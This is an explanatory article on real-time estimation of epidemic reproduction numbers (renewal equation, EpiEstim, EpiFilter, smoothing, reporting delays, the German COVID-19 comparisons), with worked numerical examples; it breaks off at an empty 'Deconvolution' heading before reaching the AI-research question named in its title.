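# Estimating epidemic reproduction numbers in real time, and whether the same methods could measure feedback in AI research

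## What the reproduction number measures and why it must be inferred

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects under the conditions at a given time, including people's contacts, their immunity and the restrictions in force. An epidemic grows while R is above one and shrinks while it is below one. The British government published R weekly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes weekly estimates for COVID-19 and influenza. Nobody measures R directly. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, call it a latent quantity, meaning that epidemiologists have to estimate it from something they can count, usually reported cases.

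*Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes R, the effective reproduction number, from two related numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, applies to a population that has no immunity and behaves as usual. The control reproduction number accounts for current restrictions but not immunity. If R0 is 4 and restrictions bring the control number down to 2, immunity in half the population is enough to stop the epidemic from growing, but only while the restrictions last. Without them, three quarters must be immune. The weekly British announcements gave the effective number, which reflects both restrictions and immunity.

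### Why one is the threshold

If 100 people are infected and R is 1.2, they infect 120 others, who infect 144, who infect 173. Ten generations after the original 100, a generation has about 620 people. If R is 0.8, the generations shrink from 100 to 80, 64 and 51, and the tenth after the original has about 11 people. That chain dies out after roughly 500 infections in all, including the first 100. If R is exactly 1, each generation is the same size as the one before.

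R measures growth per generation of infection, not per unit of time. As Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, an R of 2 means a doubling per generation, and a generation takes about three days for influenza and roughly twenty years for hepatitis C. R does determine what fraction of transmissions a health authority has to prevent to bring R down to one. That fraction is 1 − 1/R, which is half at R = 2 and a sixth at R = 1.2.

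### Today's infections and today's infecting pressure

The generation interval is the time between one person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. It varies from pair to pair, so epidemiologists describe it with a distribution. The share of onward infections that happen one day after the infector's infection is w₁, the share after two days is w₂, and so on. The shares add up to one, and the mean of the distribution is T_g.

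These weights connect past infections to present ones through the renewal equation:

expected infections today = R × Λ, where Λ = w₁ × (infections yesterday) + w₂ × (infections two days ago) + …

Λ, the total infectiousness, is the number of new infections that would occur today if each infected person infected exactly one other person in total. Demographers used the same equation earlier to calculate births. They multiply the number of women of each age by the fertility rate at that age, and the sum is the number of births that year.

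Take five days of infections, and an invented generation interval with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for one to five days (mean 2.9 days, close to influenza). The infecting pressure on day 6 is then:

| Day | New infections | Days before day 6 | Weight | Contribution to Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 4 | 0.2 | 22 |
| 3 | 120 | 3 | 0.3 | 36 |
| 4 | 130 | 2 | 0.3 | 39 |
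| 5 | 140 | 1 | 0.1 | 14 |
| | | | **Λ** | **121** |

If 150 people are infected on day 6, R is 150/121, or about 1.24. The ratio of day 6 infections to day 5 infections is only 1.07, because a day is much shorter than a generation. Real counts vary randomly around their expected value, so a single division is not enough to estimate R from them.

### Two reproduction numbers, one of which lies in the future

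The R in this calculation is the instantaneous reproduction number. Fraser (2007), in *Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic*, named it and described it as the number of people someone could expect to infect "should conditions remain unchanged". The case reproduction number is the average number of people whom those infected today will actually infect, even if conditions change.

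The instantaneous and case reproduction numbers differ when conditions change. With the weights from the table, if a lockdown halves transmission at the start of day 10, the instantaneous number drops from 1.5 on day 9 to 0.75 on day 10. The case number starts falling earlier, because people infected shortly before the lockdown spend part of their infectious period in it. It is 1.43 for people infected on day 5, 1.28 for day 6, 1.05 for day 7, 0.83 for day 8 and 0.75 for day 9. People infected on day 8 therefore infect fewer than one person each on average, even though the epidemic is still growing as fast as before on that day.

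Nobody could have known that 0.83 on day 8, because it depends on infections up to day 13. The instantaneous number depends only on the present and the past, so *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for real-time work and the case number for retrospective analysis. Near the end of the data, an uncorrected estimate of the case number is always too low, because the people infected most recently have not had time to infect anyone. For SARS, according to *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS*, that bias would be a concern for at least two weeks. The same paper's correction for secondary cases still to come works well in simulations where R stays constant. But such a correction has to assume something about the coming days, which could be wrong because a lockdown tomorrow would change the case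 number of people infected today.

The two are easy to confuse. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2021), in *Correction*, fixed a figure caption in their own guide that had paired a standard estimation method with the wrong one.

### From the growth rate to R

Early in an outbreak, there may be little data beyond how fast the daily counts are rising. If k is the exponential growth rate, infections multiply by exp(k) each day. In *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) showed how to calculate R from k.

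Imagine that everyone infects others exactly T_g days after their own infection. Today's infections are then R times those of T_g days ago. Steady growth over the same T_g days multiplies infections by exp(k·T_g). Both describe the same increase, so

R = exp(k·T_g).

If k is 0.05 a day, cases double roughly every two weeks. R is then exp(0.25), or about 1.28, if T_g is 5 days, and exp(0.40), or about 1.49, if T_g is 8 days. The epidemic curve is the same in both cases, but stopping growth requires preventing 22% of transmission in the first and 33% in the second.

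Real intervals vary, and for the general case one puts steady growth into the renewal equation. If infections today are I, then s days ago they were I·exp(−ks), and

I = R × I × ∫ w(s) exp(−ks) ds.

I cancels. What remains under the integral is the average of exp(−ks) over the generation interval. Statisticians call the average of exp(zs) the moment generating function of the distribution, M(z), so here it is M(−k), and

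R = 1/M(−k).

The formula for R depends on the distribution of generation intervals. The simplest textbook model assumes that people are infectious from the moment of infection and recover at a constant rate. This implies an exponential distribution and gives R = 1 + k·T_g, which is 1.40 rather than 1.49 at k = 0.05 and T_g = 8 days. Gostic and colleagues simulated their epidemics with a more realistic distribution of the same mean, a gamma distribution with shape 2, which has a hump and a long right tail. The formula is then R = (1 + k·T_g/2)², which gives 1.44.

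All these values lie below the one for a fixed interval, exp(k·T_g), which Wallinga and Lipsitch proved is the highest R compatible with a given growth rate and mean interval. When intervals vary, some transmissions happen early and leave more time for further infections. In a growing epidemic, this adds more to growth than late transmissions take away, so the epidemic can grow at the same rate with fewer infections per person.

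The shape of the interval distribution matters more when an epidemic grows more within one generation. For the 1918 influenza, the median growth rate across 45 American cities was 0.20 a day. With a mean interval of 2.85 days, the exponential distribution gives an R of 1.57, a fixed interval gives 1.77, and the observed intervals give 1.73. The observed intervals came from Japanese households many decades later, so the 1.73 is reliable only if the 1918 virus passed between people at a similar pace. For hepatitis C, which grew at 0.096 a year with an interval of around 20 years, the exponential distribution gives 2.9 and a fixed interval gives 6.8.

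### What a wrong generation interval does

When growth is steady, an error in the generation interval can change how far R lies from one, but it cannot move R to the other side of one. Every generation interval s is longer than zero, so if the growth rate k is positive, exp(−ks) is always below one. Its average, M(−k), is then also below one, and R = 1/M(−k) is above one. If k is negative, exp(−ks) and its average are above one, so R is below one. This holds whatever the mean or shape of the interval distribution.

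In simulations by Gostic and colleagues, assuming too long an interval typically pushed estimates of R further from one, and assuming too short an interval pulled them closer. Either error had little effect when the true R was near one. When Parag and colleagues gave their estimation procedure an Ebola interval that was a third too short, the estimates of R shifted, but the growth rates derived from them stayed mostly stable.

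Errors of that size and larger are common. For the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, *Estimating the generation time for SARS-CoV-2 transmission using United States household data* gives a mean generation time of 3.5 days, while *Intrinsic generation time of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* gives 6.8 days, based on contact tracing in an Italian province. At a growth rate of 0.05 a day, the fixed-interval formula gives an R of 1.19 with the first estimate and 1.40 with the second.

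The interval in the renewal equation is itself hard to observe. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* (Champredon and Dushoff, 2015) distinguishes this intrinsic interval, which describes how infectious a person is over time, from the intervals that contact tracers can observe. Tracers see only the contacts that led to infection, and a household soon runs low on people left to infect. Many analysts instead use the serial interval, the time between the onset of symptoms in the infector and in the person infected, because it is easier to record. In theory it has the same mean as the generation time, but in the Italian households it averaged 2.4 days, barely a third of the generation time estimated from the same outbreak.

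Around a turning point, when people most want to know whether R is above or below one, the answer can depend on the assumed generation interval, unlike during steady growth. Suppose that infections on successive days run 80, 100, 120, 120 and 110. If everyone infects others after exactly one day, R on the last day is 110/120, or 0.92. If everyone does so after three days, it is 110/100, or 1.10. Parag, Cowling and Lambert (2023) note in *Angular reproduction numbers improve estimates of transmissibility* that the interval doesn't matter when infections have been level for long enough, because Λ then equals that level under any weights and R is one.

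The interval can also change during an epidemic. Isolating people once they fall ill shortens it by preventing their later transmissions. In mainland China the mean serial interval fell from 7.8 to 2.6 days in early 2020, and Parag and colleagues show that holding the interval fixed through such a change biases the estimate of R. R can even fall while the epidemic speeds up. For example, if R falls from 1.5 to 1.3 while the interval shortens from exactly eight days to exactly four, growth rises from 5.1% to 6.6% a day.

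A smaller complication is that infections can take a few days to follow the course R implies, even when R is right. In one British model of the first lockdown, described by Pellis and colleagues, R fell from 2.5 to below 0.5. Modelled infections dropped steeply, then rose again, and took about three days to settle into the course implied by such a low R. That was the model's average time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. People infected just before the lockdown were still becoming infectious, so the infection pressure kept building for a while.

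### From infection to report

All of this has assumed a list of infections by date, but no such list exists. Suppose someone catches COVID-19 at a dinner on 1 March.

*Estimation of the incubation period and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* puts the mean incubation period, from infection to symptoms, at 4.9 days for the Alpha variant and 4.5 for Delta. This period varies from person to person, so people infected at the same dinner may fall ill days apart. Incubation therefore both delays and blurs the epidemic curve, and a sharp drop in infections shows up later as a gradual decline in new illnesses. About half of the transmission in that study took place before the infector had symptoms.

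Most infected people who have no symptoms, or who stay home with a cough, never enter the data, so the case count is too low. The fraction of infections that are recorded is called ascertainment. If this fraction stays constant, it cancels out of the ratio that defines R, which is why Fraser could recommend the method even for polio, where only about one infection in 200 leads to disease.

Our dinner guest feels ill on 6 March and takes a test on the 8th. Whether and when people get tested depends on supplies, rules and opening hours as well as on the virus. Daily counts therefore dip at weekends, and a testing drive can look like a surge in transmission.

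The laboratory then has to send the result to the health agency, which is the last part of the reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data. The newest counts are too low because some recent cases have not yet been reported, a problem called right truncation. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* warns that naive estimates therefore probably understate how serious an outbreak currently is. The delay can also change. *Quantifying Heterogeneous Impacts of Geolocated mHealth Tracing on Spatiotemporal Transmission* assumes a reporting lag of three days at the start of an outbreak that shrinks daily to one as the response gets organised. Cases found on three successive days, with delays of three, two and one days, would then all appear in the same day's report.

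Agencies add another distortion when they publish weekly totals, because two generations of Omicron infections can occur within a week. Analysts may also combine the published series with an interval that doesn't match its dates. *Inferring Diagnostic Serial Intervals to Understand COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics* notes that analysts commonly pair cases dated by report with serial intervals measured from symptom onset in one person to symptom onset in the person they infect.

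Other data sources have longer delays. Pellis and colleagues give about ten days from infection to hospital admission, and around three weeks to death. Even case reports can be slow. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* estimates that reported infections in Spain's first wave peaked 16 days after the exposures that caused them, with regional delays ranging from 8 days in Extremadura to 20 in Catalonia. Incubation accounts for only about five of the 16 days, and waiting for tests, results and paperwork took up the rest. The original strain had a mean generation interval of about five days, according to the pooled estimate in *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time*, so the virus had passed through roughly three more generations by the time the peak appeared in the Spanish reports.

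## From a series of infections to an estimate of R

Suppose for now that the list of infections by date is complete. Chance still makes a single day's ratio of infections to Λ unreliable. *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that pools several days to average out some of this random variation. The method is called EpiEstim, after its software, and Gostic and colleagues recommend it for near-real-time work.

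### The sliding window

EpiEstim assumes that R has stayed constant over a window of the last k days, and that the number of infections on each of those days follows a Poisson distribution with mean R × Λ. A Poisson distribution describes how many events happen when many are possible, each is unlikely, and they are independent. Its variance equals its mean, so if the expected number of infections is 100, the actual number is within about 10 of that on two days out of three.

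As a function of R, the probability of seeing C infections on a day is proportional to R^C × exp(−RΛ). Multiplying the days of the window together gives

R^(cases in the window) × exp(−R × summed Λ).

EpiEstim combines this with a prior, which is a distribution of the values of R that seemed plausible before anyone looked at the counts. The prior is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate c, proportional to R^(a − 1) × exp(−cR). The product of the two is

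R^(a + cases − 1) × exp(−(c + summed Λ) × R).

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + cases and rate c + summed Λ. This distribution, called the posterior, is EpiEstim's estimate of R. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate, and its standard deviation is the square root of the shape, divided by the rate, so a spreadsheet can do the whole calculation.

The default prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, which corresponds to a shape of 1 and a rate of 0.2. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* still uses it. Now take a week in which Λ adds up to 100 and 120 people catch the disease. The posterior has shape 121 and rate 100.2. Its mean is 1.21, and its central 95% runs from 1.00 to 1.43. With ten times fewer or ten times more infections, the ratio of cases to Λ is the same but the interval is very different:

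| Summed Λ | Cases | Mean estimate of R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1.27 | 0.68 to 2.06 |
| 100 | 120 | 1.21 | 1.00 to 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.20 | 1.13 to 1.27 |

The prior has the same effect as adding one case and 0.2 units of Λ. This hardly matters in a large outbreak, but the prior dominates the estimate when a disease has almost disappeared. If Λ over the window adds up to only 0.1 and there are no new cases, the mean estimate is 1/0.3, or 3.3. The estimate is this high because there is too little data to pull it far from the prior's mean of 5, not because transmission has changed.

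Gostic and colleagues point out a different reason why estimates at the start of a series are often too high. The people who infected the first recorded cases are missing from the list, so Λ is too small.

Otherwise the method does well if its inputs are right. Gostic and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which interventions cut the basic reproduction number from 2 to 0.8 and partly lifting them then raised it to 1.15. With the correct generation interval and a one-day window, EpiEstim followed both jumps. Bettencourt and Ribeiro's method, which implies an exponential generation interval, underestimated R while it was high. But the one-day window was enough only because the simulated counts contained no random noise.

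### Infections from elsewhere

The estimator assumes that every new case was infected by an earlier case in the series, which is false for travellers who arrive infected. Suppose a region records 100 new cases when Λ is 90, and 30 of the 100 caught the disease abroad. Counting all 100 gives an R of 100/90, or 1.11. Only 70 were infected in the region, so the local R is 70/90, or 0.78.

Travellers still belong in Λ because they can infect local people after they arrive. If 30% of past cases were also imported, deleting travellers from the data altogether would lower Λ from 90 to 63, and the estimate of R would again be too high, at 70/63 = 1.11.

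Case numbers can even grow in such a region while R is below one. With 30 infected arrivals per generation and an R of 0.78, total cases rise to 135 per generation and stay there, because those 135 cases produce 105 local infections and another 30 arrive. A health authority that saw only the totals might close schools when it should be testing arrivals at the airport.

Thompson, Stockwin and colleagues (2019), in *Improved inference of time-varying reproduction numbers during infectious disease outbreaks*, say it is vital to account for imported cases, and demonstrate a method for doing so on outbreaks of influenza, Ebola and MERS. The method requires knowing which cases are imported, but the classification doesn't have to be perfect. In the example, R stays below one as long as more than 10 of the 100 cases came from abroad. Gostic and colleagues warn that estimates are likely to be inaccurate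 when imported cases make up a large proportion of the total, as can happen at the beginning or end of an epidemic.

### Noise against lag

A longer window contains more cases, which makes the estimate steadier, but it also contains more of the past. Suppose Λ stays at 20 a day for simplicity, and R drops overnight from 1.3 to 0.8:

| Window | Typical random error when R is near one | Day of the new regime on which the expected estimate first falls below one |
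|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.22 | 1st |
| 3 days | 0.13 | 2nd |
| 7 days | 0.08 | 5th |
| 14 days | 0.06 | 9th |

The one-day window responds quickly to changes in R but is unreliable. If R were 1.1, the one-day window would give an estimate below one on about three days in ten. The seven-day window would do so about one time in eight, but it takes most of a week to show a real drop in R.

When R drifts steadily, the estimate from a k-day window roughly equals R at the middle of the window, (k − 1)/2 days ago. Some studies therefore shift their estimates back by k/2 days. This lines up the curve with past events, but the shifted curve ends several days before today, so it doesn't show today's R.

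The delays from successive smoothing steps can add up. The English influenza study spreads weekly counts evenly over the days of the week, takes a 14-day rolling mean and then applies a 14-day window. If the rolling mean averages each day with the 13 days before it, the last two steps alone delay the estimate by about 13 days. The study assumes a mean serial interval of 3.6 days, so the delay would be more than three generations of influenza. Such a delay is tolerable for describing the course of a season, but less so for deciding what to do next week.

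### Letting R drift

A window gives full weight to every day inside it and none to earlier days. *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence* (Parag, 2021) introduced EpiFilter, which has no window. It assumes that R follows a random walk, in which each day's R is the previous day's plus a random step. The step has a standard deviation of η × √R, where η is a setting. With the default η of 0.1, an R near one typically moves by about 0.1 a day.

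EpiFilter starts from yesterday's distribution of R and widens it, because R may have changed since then. It then multiplies the probability of each possible R by the Poisson probability of today's count at that R, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. It repeats this each day.

Suppose yesterday's estimate was 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and today there are 90 cases with a Λ of 100. Today's count alone gives an estimate of 0.9. With normal approximations throughout, the new estimate is 0.99. If there are instead 9 cases with a Λ of 10, today's count alone still gives 0.9, but it is much weaker evidence, so the new estimate only falls to 1.14. This helps explain Parag's finding that EpiFilter is steadier than several existing methods when cases are few.

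The procedure so far gives a filtered estimate of R, which uses only data up to the day being estimated. EpiFilter can then run backwards through the data to get a smoothed estimate, which also uses later days. These later counts add information about R for days in the middle of an outbreak. The most recent day has no later counts yet, so its filtered and smoothed estimates are the same, and its smoothed estimate will probably change once another week of data is available.

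A random walk can also be used with other calculations. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) uses particle filters, which represent the distribution of R by a large number of candidate values. The computer moves each candidate by a random step and weights it by how well it accounts for the new count. It then draws a new set in which candidates with higher weights appear more often. Almost any rule can be used to move the candidates, so the same code can reproduce many existing estimators.

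### Smooth curves and kinked ones

EpiNow2, a package from the epiforecasts group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, models R with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which values on nearby days are correlated. Along with R, EpiNow2 estimates how far the correlation extends in time and how large the variations are. According to *Gaussian process priors with Markov properties for effective reproduction number inference* (2025), the default applies the process to the day-to-day changes in the logarithm of R. The average change under this prior is zero, so after the data end, the curve gradually levels off at about its last value.

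The estimate for the last day is therefore partly an extrapolation. If R has been rising and continues to rise, today's estimate will tend to be too low until later data raise it. The uncertainty interval widens towards the present to allow for this.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *rtestim*, use trend filtering, which fits a curve to the counts while penalising bends. The penalty depends on the absolute size of the bends, which favours a few sharp bends over many slight ones. The curve can therefore stay smooth for weeks and still turn abruptly when a lockdown begins. A Gaussian process with a single correlation length is less able to do both.

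At the end of the series, however, there are no later counts to constrain the curve, so a few unusual counts can tilt it. In *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, Goldwasser (2026) therefore adds an extra smoothness penalty for the most recent days to his method, ConvRt. On COVID-19 and influenza data, ConvRt gave similar results to leading methods with a fraction of the computation.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference*, argue that assuming R is constant within a window delays the detection of sudden changes caused by interventions. They train a neural network to map recent case counts and the date to R, and present this as avoiding hard-coded assumptions about how R moves. But their training objective still penalizes day-to-day changes in R, and someone has to choose the penalty's weight. Some choice about how much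 to smooth R seems unavoidable, because without smoothing, R could jump every day to whatever value matches that day's count exactly, and the estimate would be as noisy as one from a one-day window.

### Whether the intervals are wide enough

A 95% interval should contain the true R 95% of the time. To test this, Steyn and Parag (2025), in *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, simulated epidemics in which they knew R. When R rose and fell in a smooth wave, the intervals from EpiEstim's default settings contained it only 8.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for EpiFilter's default settings. When R jumped between constant levels, EpiEstim's intervals contained it 74.4% of the time.

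The intervals fail because they allow for random noise in the counts but not for lag. If R keeps changing, an average over the past week is always behind, so the interval is centred on an out-of-date value. More cases make this worse, because the interval narrows as the noise shrinks but the lag stays the same. The method also assumes that R was constant over the past seven days. Successive windows share six days, so this assumption can hold every day only if R never changes.

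Steyn and Parag's remedy is to treat the window length as unknown. For every length from 1 to 30 days, they calculate the probability of each day's count under the model, given the counts up to the day before. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole series shows how well each length predicted the counts. The final estimate averages over all lengths, giving more weight to those that predicted better. They do the same for η in EpiFilter.

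EpiEstim's coverage rose to 81.1% for the wave and 94.4% for the jumps, and EpiFilter's rose to 92.2% for the wave. These gains are large, but the percentages seem to come from one simulated epidemic of each kind and could differ in another. EpiEstim's coverage for the wave is still below 95% because using a window of any length means treating R as constant for at least that long.

The choice of smoothing mattered during Auckland's 2021 outbreak of the Delta variant. On 13 September the government announced that restrictions had brought R "down to consistently below one" and that it would relax them the following week. With the averaged settings, both estimators' intervals extended above one by 11 September, and their central estimates were above one on the 13th. With EpiEstim's default settings, the central estimate did not pass one until 30 September.

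The averaged versions gave an earlier warning of growth in mid-September, but their whole interval for R wasn't above one until 30 September, just a day before the defaults. They favoured a window of only two days in Auckland, perhaps partly because Steyn and Parag had already smoothed the counts with a five-day average.

New Zealand's official modellers reported an R below one on 29 August, two days before any version in the study did. They assumed that R had one constant value before the August lockdown and another after it. Each value is then estimated from many days of data, so estimates come sooner and have narrow intervals, but the intervals are too narrow if the assumption is wrong.

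Intervals can also be too narrow because the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. One person may infect twenty others at a wedding while most people infect nobody, and those twenty infections are not independent. If the variance of the counts were four times their mean, the standard deviation in the example with 120 cases would double, and the interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.6 instead of 1.00 to 1.43. Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, replaced the Poisson distribution in EpiEstim's method with a negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for the variance. This made the intervals for German COVID-19 data considerably wider. The Poisson intervals had been so narrow that the line for the estimate almost hid them on a graph.

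Official figures had similar problems. According to *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, the intervals published by the German and Austrian authorities were too narrow to capture the real uncertainty. Brockhaus and colleagues explain that the German interval reflected only the uncertainty about recent case counts and left out the uncertainty of the estimation itself.

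### Eight estimates for Germany

On 27 October 2020, the governor of Bavaria, Markus Söder, cited an R of 0.57 for his state, and opposition politicians demanded looser restrictions. That day, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, put Bavaria's R at 0.9. Söder's number came from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, whose model had a mean generation time of 10.3 days, compared with 4 days at the Robert Koch Institute. A longer generation time pushes R away from one. But the formula for a fixed interval converts an R of 0.9 with a 4-day interval to only about 0.76 with a 10.3-day one, so other differences between the methods must account for the rest of the gap.

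Brockhaus and colleagues collected the national estimates of R that eight research teams published during the pandemic. To see how well the real-time estimates held up, they compared each one from October 2020 to July 2021 with the estimate the same team published 70 days later for the same date. To see why the teams disagreed, they reran or adapted the teams' methods on data from April 2020 to June 2021, making the settings increasingly similar.

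The teams had made quite different choices. The last column shows how often the 95% intervals published at the time contained the team's own later estimate:

| Team | Smoothing of R | Mean generation time (days) | Intervals containing the later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Koch Institute | 7-day window | 4.0 | nearly all for dates at least 9 days back, fewer for recent dates |
| Ilmenau | 1-day window | 5.6 | nearly all for dates at least 14 days back, none at 8 days back |
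| ETH Zurich | 3-day window, after smoothing the counts | 4.8 | 40% to 75% |
| Swiss Data Science Center | 4-day window, after smoothing the counts | 4.8 | about 25%, and 10% for the newest |
| epiforecasts | Gaussian process | 3.6 | about 95%, with a dip from 4 to 14 days back |
| Jülich | random walk | 4.7 | about 95% |
| globalrt | random walk | 7.0 | 100% |
| Helmholtz Centre | 10-day window, then a 7-day average | 10.3 | no intervals published |

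Ilmenau's value is zero because its one-day window relied entirely on the newest count, which was still incomplete, and the team didn't correct for that. Its estimates for dates eight days back changed by 0.31 on average. Jülich and globalrt did well in the last column, but with intervals so wide that they almost always included one and so seldom showed whether the epidemic was growing.

The Helmholtz Centre's estimates hardly changed after publication. Each drew on 16 days of data because of the long window and additional averaging, so a few revised counts could not change it much. This stability is therefore poor evidence that the estimates were right. Brockhaus and colleagues treat agreement between an estimate and its later revisions as necessary for reliability but not sufficient.

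The later revisions often changed whether the estimates showed the epidemic growing or shrinking. For the most recent dates, more than a third of Jülich's central estimates of R ended up on the other side of one. About half of such reversals across the teams were small changes close to one, which Brockhaus and colleagues excluded when they counted only moves from below 0.97 to above 1.03 or the reverse.

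Two teams' estimates for the same day differed by 0.15 on average, which is a lot when most estimates lay between 0.75 and 1.25. The average difference ranged from 0.03 for the closest pairs of teams to 0.32 between Ilmenau and the Helmholtz Centre, which used the shortest and longest windows and very different generation times.

Brockhaus and colleagues then gave all the methods the same data source, generation time and, where they used one, window length, and lined up their dates. The differences between pairs shrank to between 0.01 and 0.07. Aligning the window length and the generation time helped especially. In a separate test, the researchers started from a basic version of EpiEstim and changed one choice at a time. Changing either the window length or the generation time moved the estimates more than switching to another team's statistical method. The researchers didn't calculate what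 percentage of the original 0.15 came from each cause, and any such division would depend on the order in which the differences were removed.

Reported cases follow a weekly rhythm that has little to do with transmission, so windows that are not a multiple of seven days produce an estimate of R that rises and falls every week. ETH Zurich and the Swiss Data Science Center could use windows of three and four days only because they smoothed the counts first.

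### No agreed test of accuracy

The standardised methods could agree and still be wrong, because they could all share the same wrong generation time. Nobody can look up the true R, even years later. Researchers and public health practitioners at a workshop in September 2024 concluded that the field has no agreed metrics for evaluating estimates of R (Milando et al.). Researchers have mostly compared estimates by looking at curves on a graph.

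The curves are difficult to line up because software packages differ in what they count as the first day of an outbreak and in whether they assign an estimate to the middle or the end of its window. At the workshop, one package's results sometimes lagged behind another's, and participants could not explain the lag from the documentation.

When estimates of R differ, they can be combined, as Britain did during the pandemic. Milando and colleagues see some merit in this. But Brockhaus and colleagues note that the estimates usually come from the same data and so are not independent, and that it is unclear what assumptions a combined figure represents.

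Another idea from the workshop is to turn each estimate of R into a forecast of cases and score the forecast, because cases, unlike R, can be counted. Milando and colleagues knew of no published example, but Steyn and Parag had already scored one-day-ahead forecasts in their 2025 study. Averaging over the smoothing settings improved the scores in almost every real dataset they tried.

Forecast scores help in choosing how much to smooth, but they are much less useful for checking the level of R because, as Brockhaus and colleagues point out, errors in R and in the generation time can cancel. In the earlier example with a growth rate of 0.05 a day, R was 1.28 with a five-day interval and 1.49 with an eight-day one. Both versions predict the same number of cases while that growth continues, so they get the same score.

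## Moving reports back to the time of infection

Estimating R requires the number of infections on each date, but health agencies only have the number of reports. Treating reports as infections makes the estimated R lag the true R by roughly the mean delay from infection to report, according to Gostic and colleagues. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* notes that Austria's health agency did this during the pandemic. Because the delay varies between cases, it also blurs sudden changes, which is harder to correct than the lag.

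### How a step becomes a slope

Of the infections that eventually lead to a report, let d₁ be the share reported after one day, d₂ the share after two days, and so on. Then

expected reports today = d₁ × (infections yesterday) + d₂ × (infections two days ago) + …

This has the same form as Λ, except that the weights describe reporting instead of transmission. Mathematicians call such a weighted sum a convolution.

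Suppose that reports arrive four to eight days after infection, with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the mean delay is six days. A lockdown cuts R overnight from 1.3 to 0.8 at the start of day 1. With the five-day generation interval from the first section, no random noise and a report for every infection, the numbers are:

| Day | True R | Infections | Reports | R calculated from reports |
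|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1,000 | 578 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 675 | 633 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 618 | 836 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 568 | 874 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 522 | 871 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 490 | 770 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 453 | 714 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 420 | 658 | 0.80 |

Infections drop by a third overnight, but reports keep rising until day 5. Reports peak at only 874 because those for the 1,000 people infected on day 0 arrive over five days. R calculated from reports is a weighted average of the true R four to eight days earlier. It therefore falls from 1.30 to 0.80 over five days, and first drops below one on day 7, six days after the true R does.

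### Shifting the curve and subtracting random delays

The simplest correction is to move the whole curve back by the mean delay, which requires only the reports and that one number. In the example, R then crosses one on the right day, but it seems to start falling on day −1, two days before the lockdown. The curve also ends six days before the latest report.

Subtracting a random draw from the delay distribution from each report date allows for variation in delays, but it spreads the estimated infection dates too widely. The drawn delay is unrelated to the person's actual delay, so someone whose report took eight days may draw a delay of four, which puts the infection four days too late. Gostic and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people all infected on the same day. The reports are spread over many days, and subtracting random delays spreads them out further because it adds the variance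 of the reporting delay a second time.

| Day of infection | True R | Reports shifted by six days | Random delays subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| −1 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The extra blurring usefully smooths out weekend dips, but it also smooths out real changes in R. Subtracting random delays also creates a false decline at the end of the series. Suppose infections and reports have both been level at 1,000 a day for weeks. The subtraction then gives 900, 700, 300 and 100 infections for the last four dates that receive any, because the other infections on those dates haven't been reported yet.

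Gostic and colleagues compared these corrections on the simulated epidemic they had used to test EpiEstim. They generated delayed cases and deaths from it, cut the series off at day 150 and tried to recover the infections. Deconvolution, which tries to reverse the blurring, recovered peaks and valleys best, followed by shifting and then by subtracting random delays. Only the deconvolution included a correction for recent infections not yet in the data, so the comparison is less fair near the end of the series.

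The errors were larger when the delay was more variable. Shifting recovered both infections and R reasonably well from cases, whose delays were short and accurately known, but not from deaths, whose delays were longer and more variable. The errors in R were largest while R was changing. Gostic and colleagues therefore consider a shift tolerable if delays are short, fairly uniform and well known, and R isn't changing quickly. Otherwise they recommend deconvolution or a model that includes the delay. They also advise using data recorded soon after infection, such as dates of symptom onset, if the quality is good enough.

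All three corrections misdate changes in R if the assumed delay distribution is badly wrong. Shifting and deconvolution may still give a better idea of how much R changed, but they make the timing of the change look more precise than it is.

### Deconvolution

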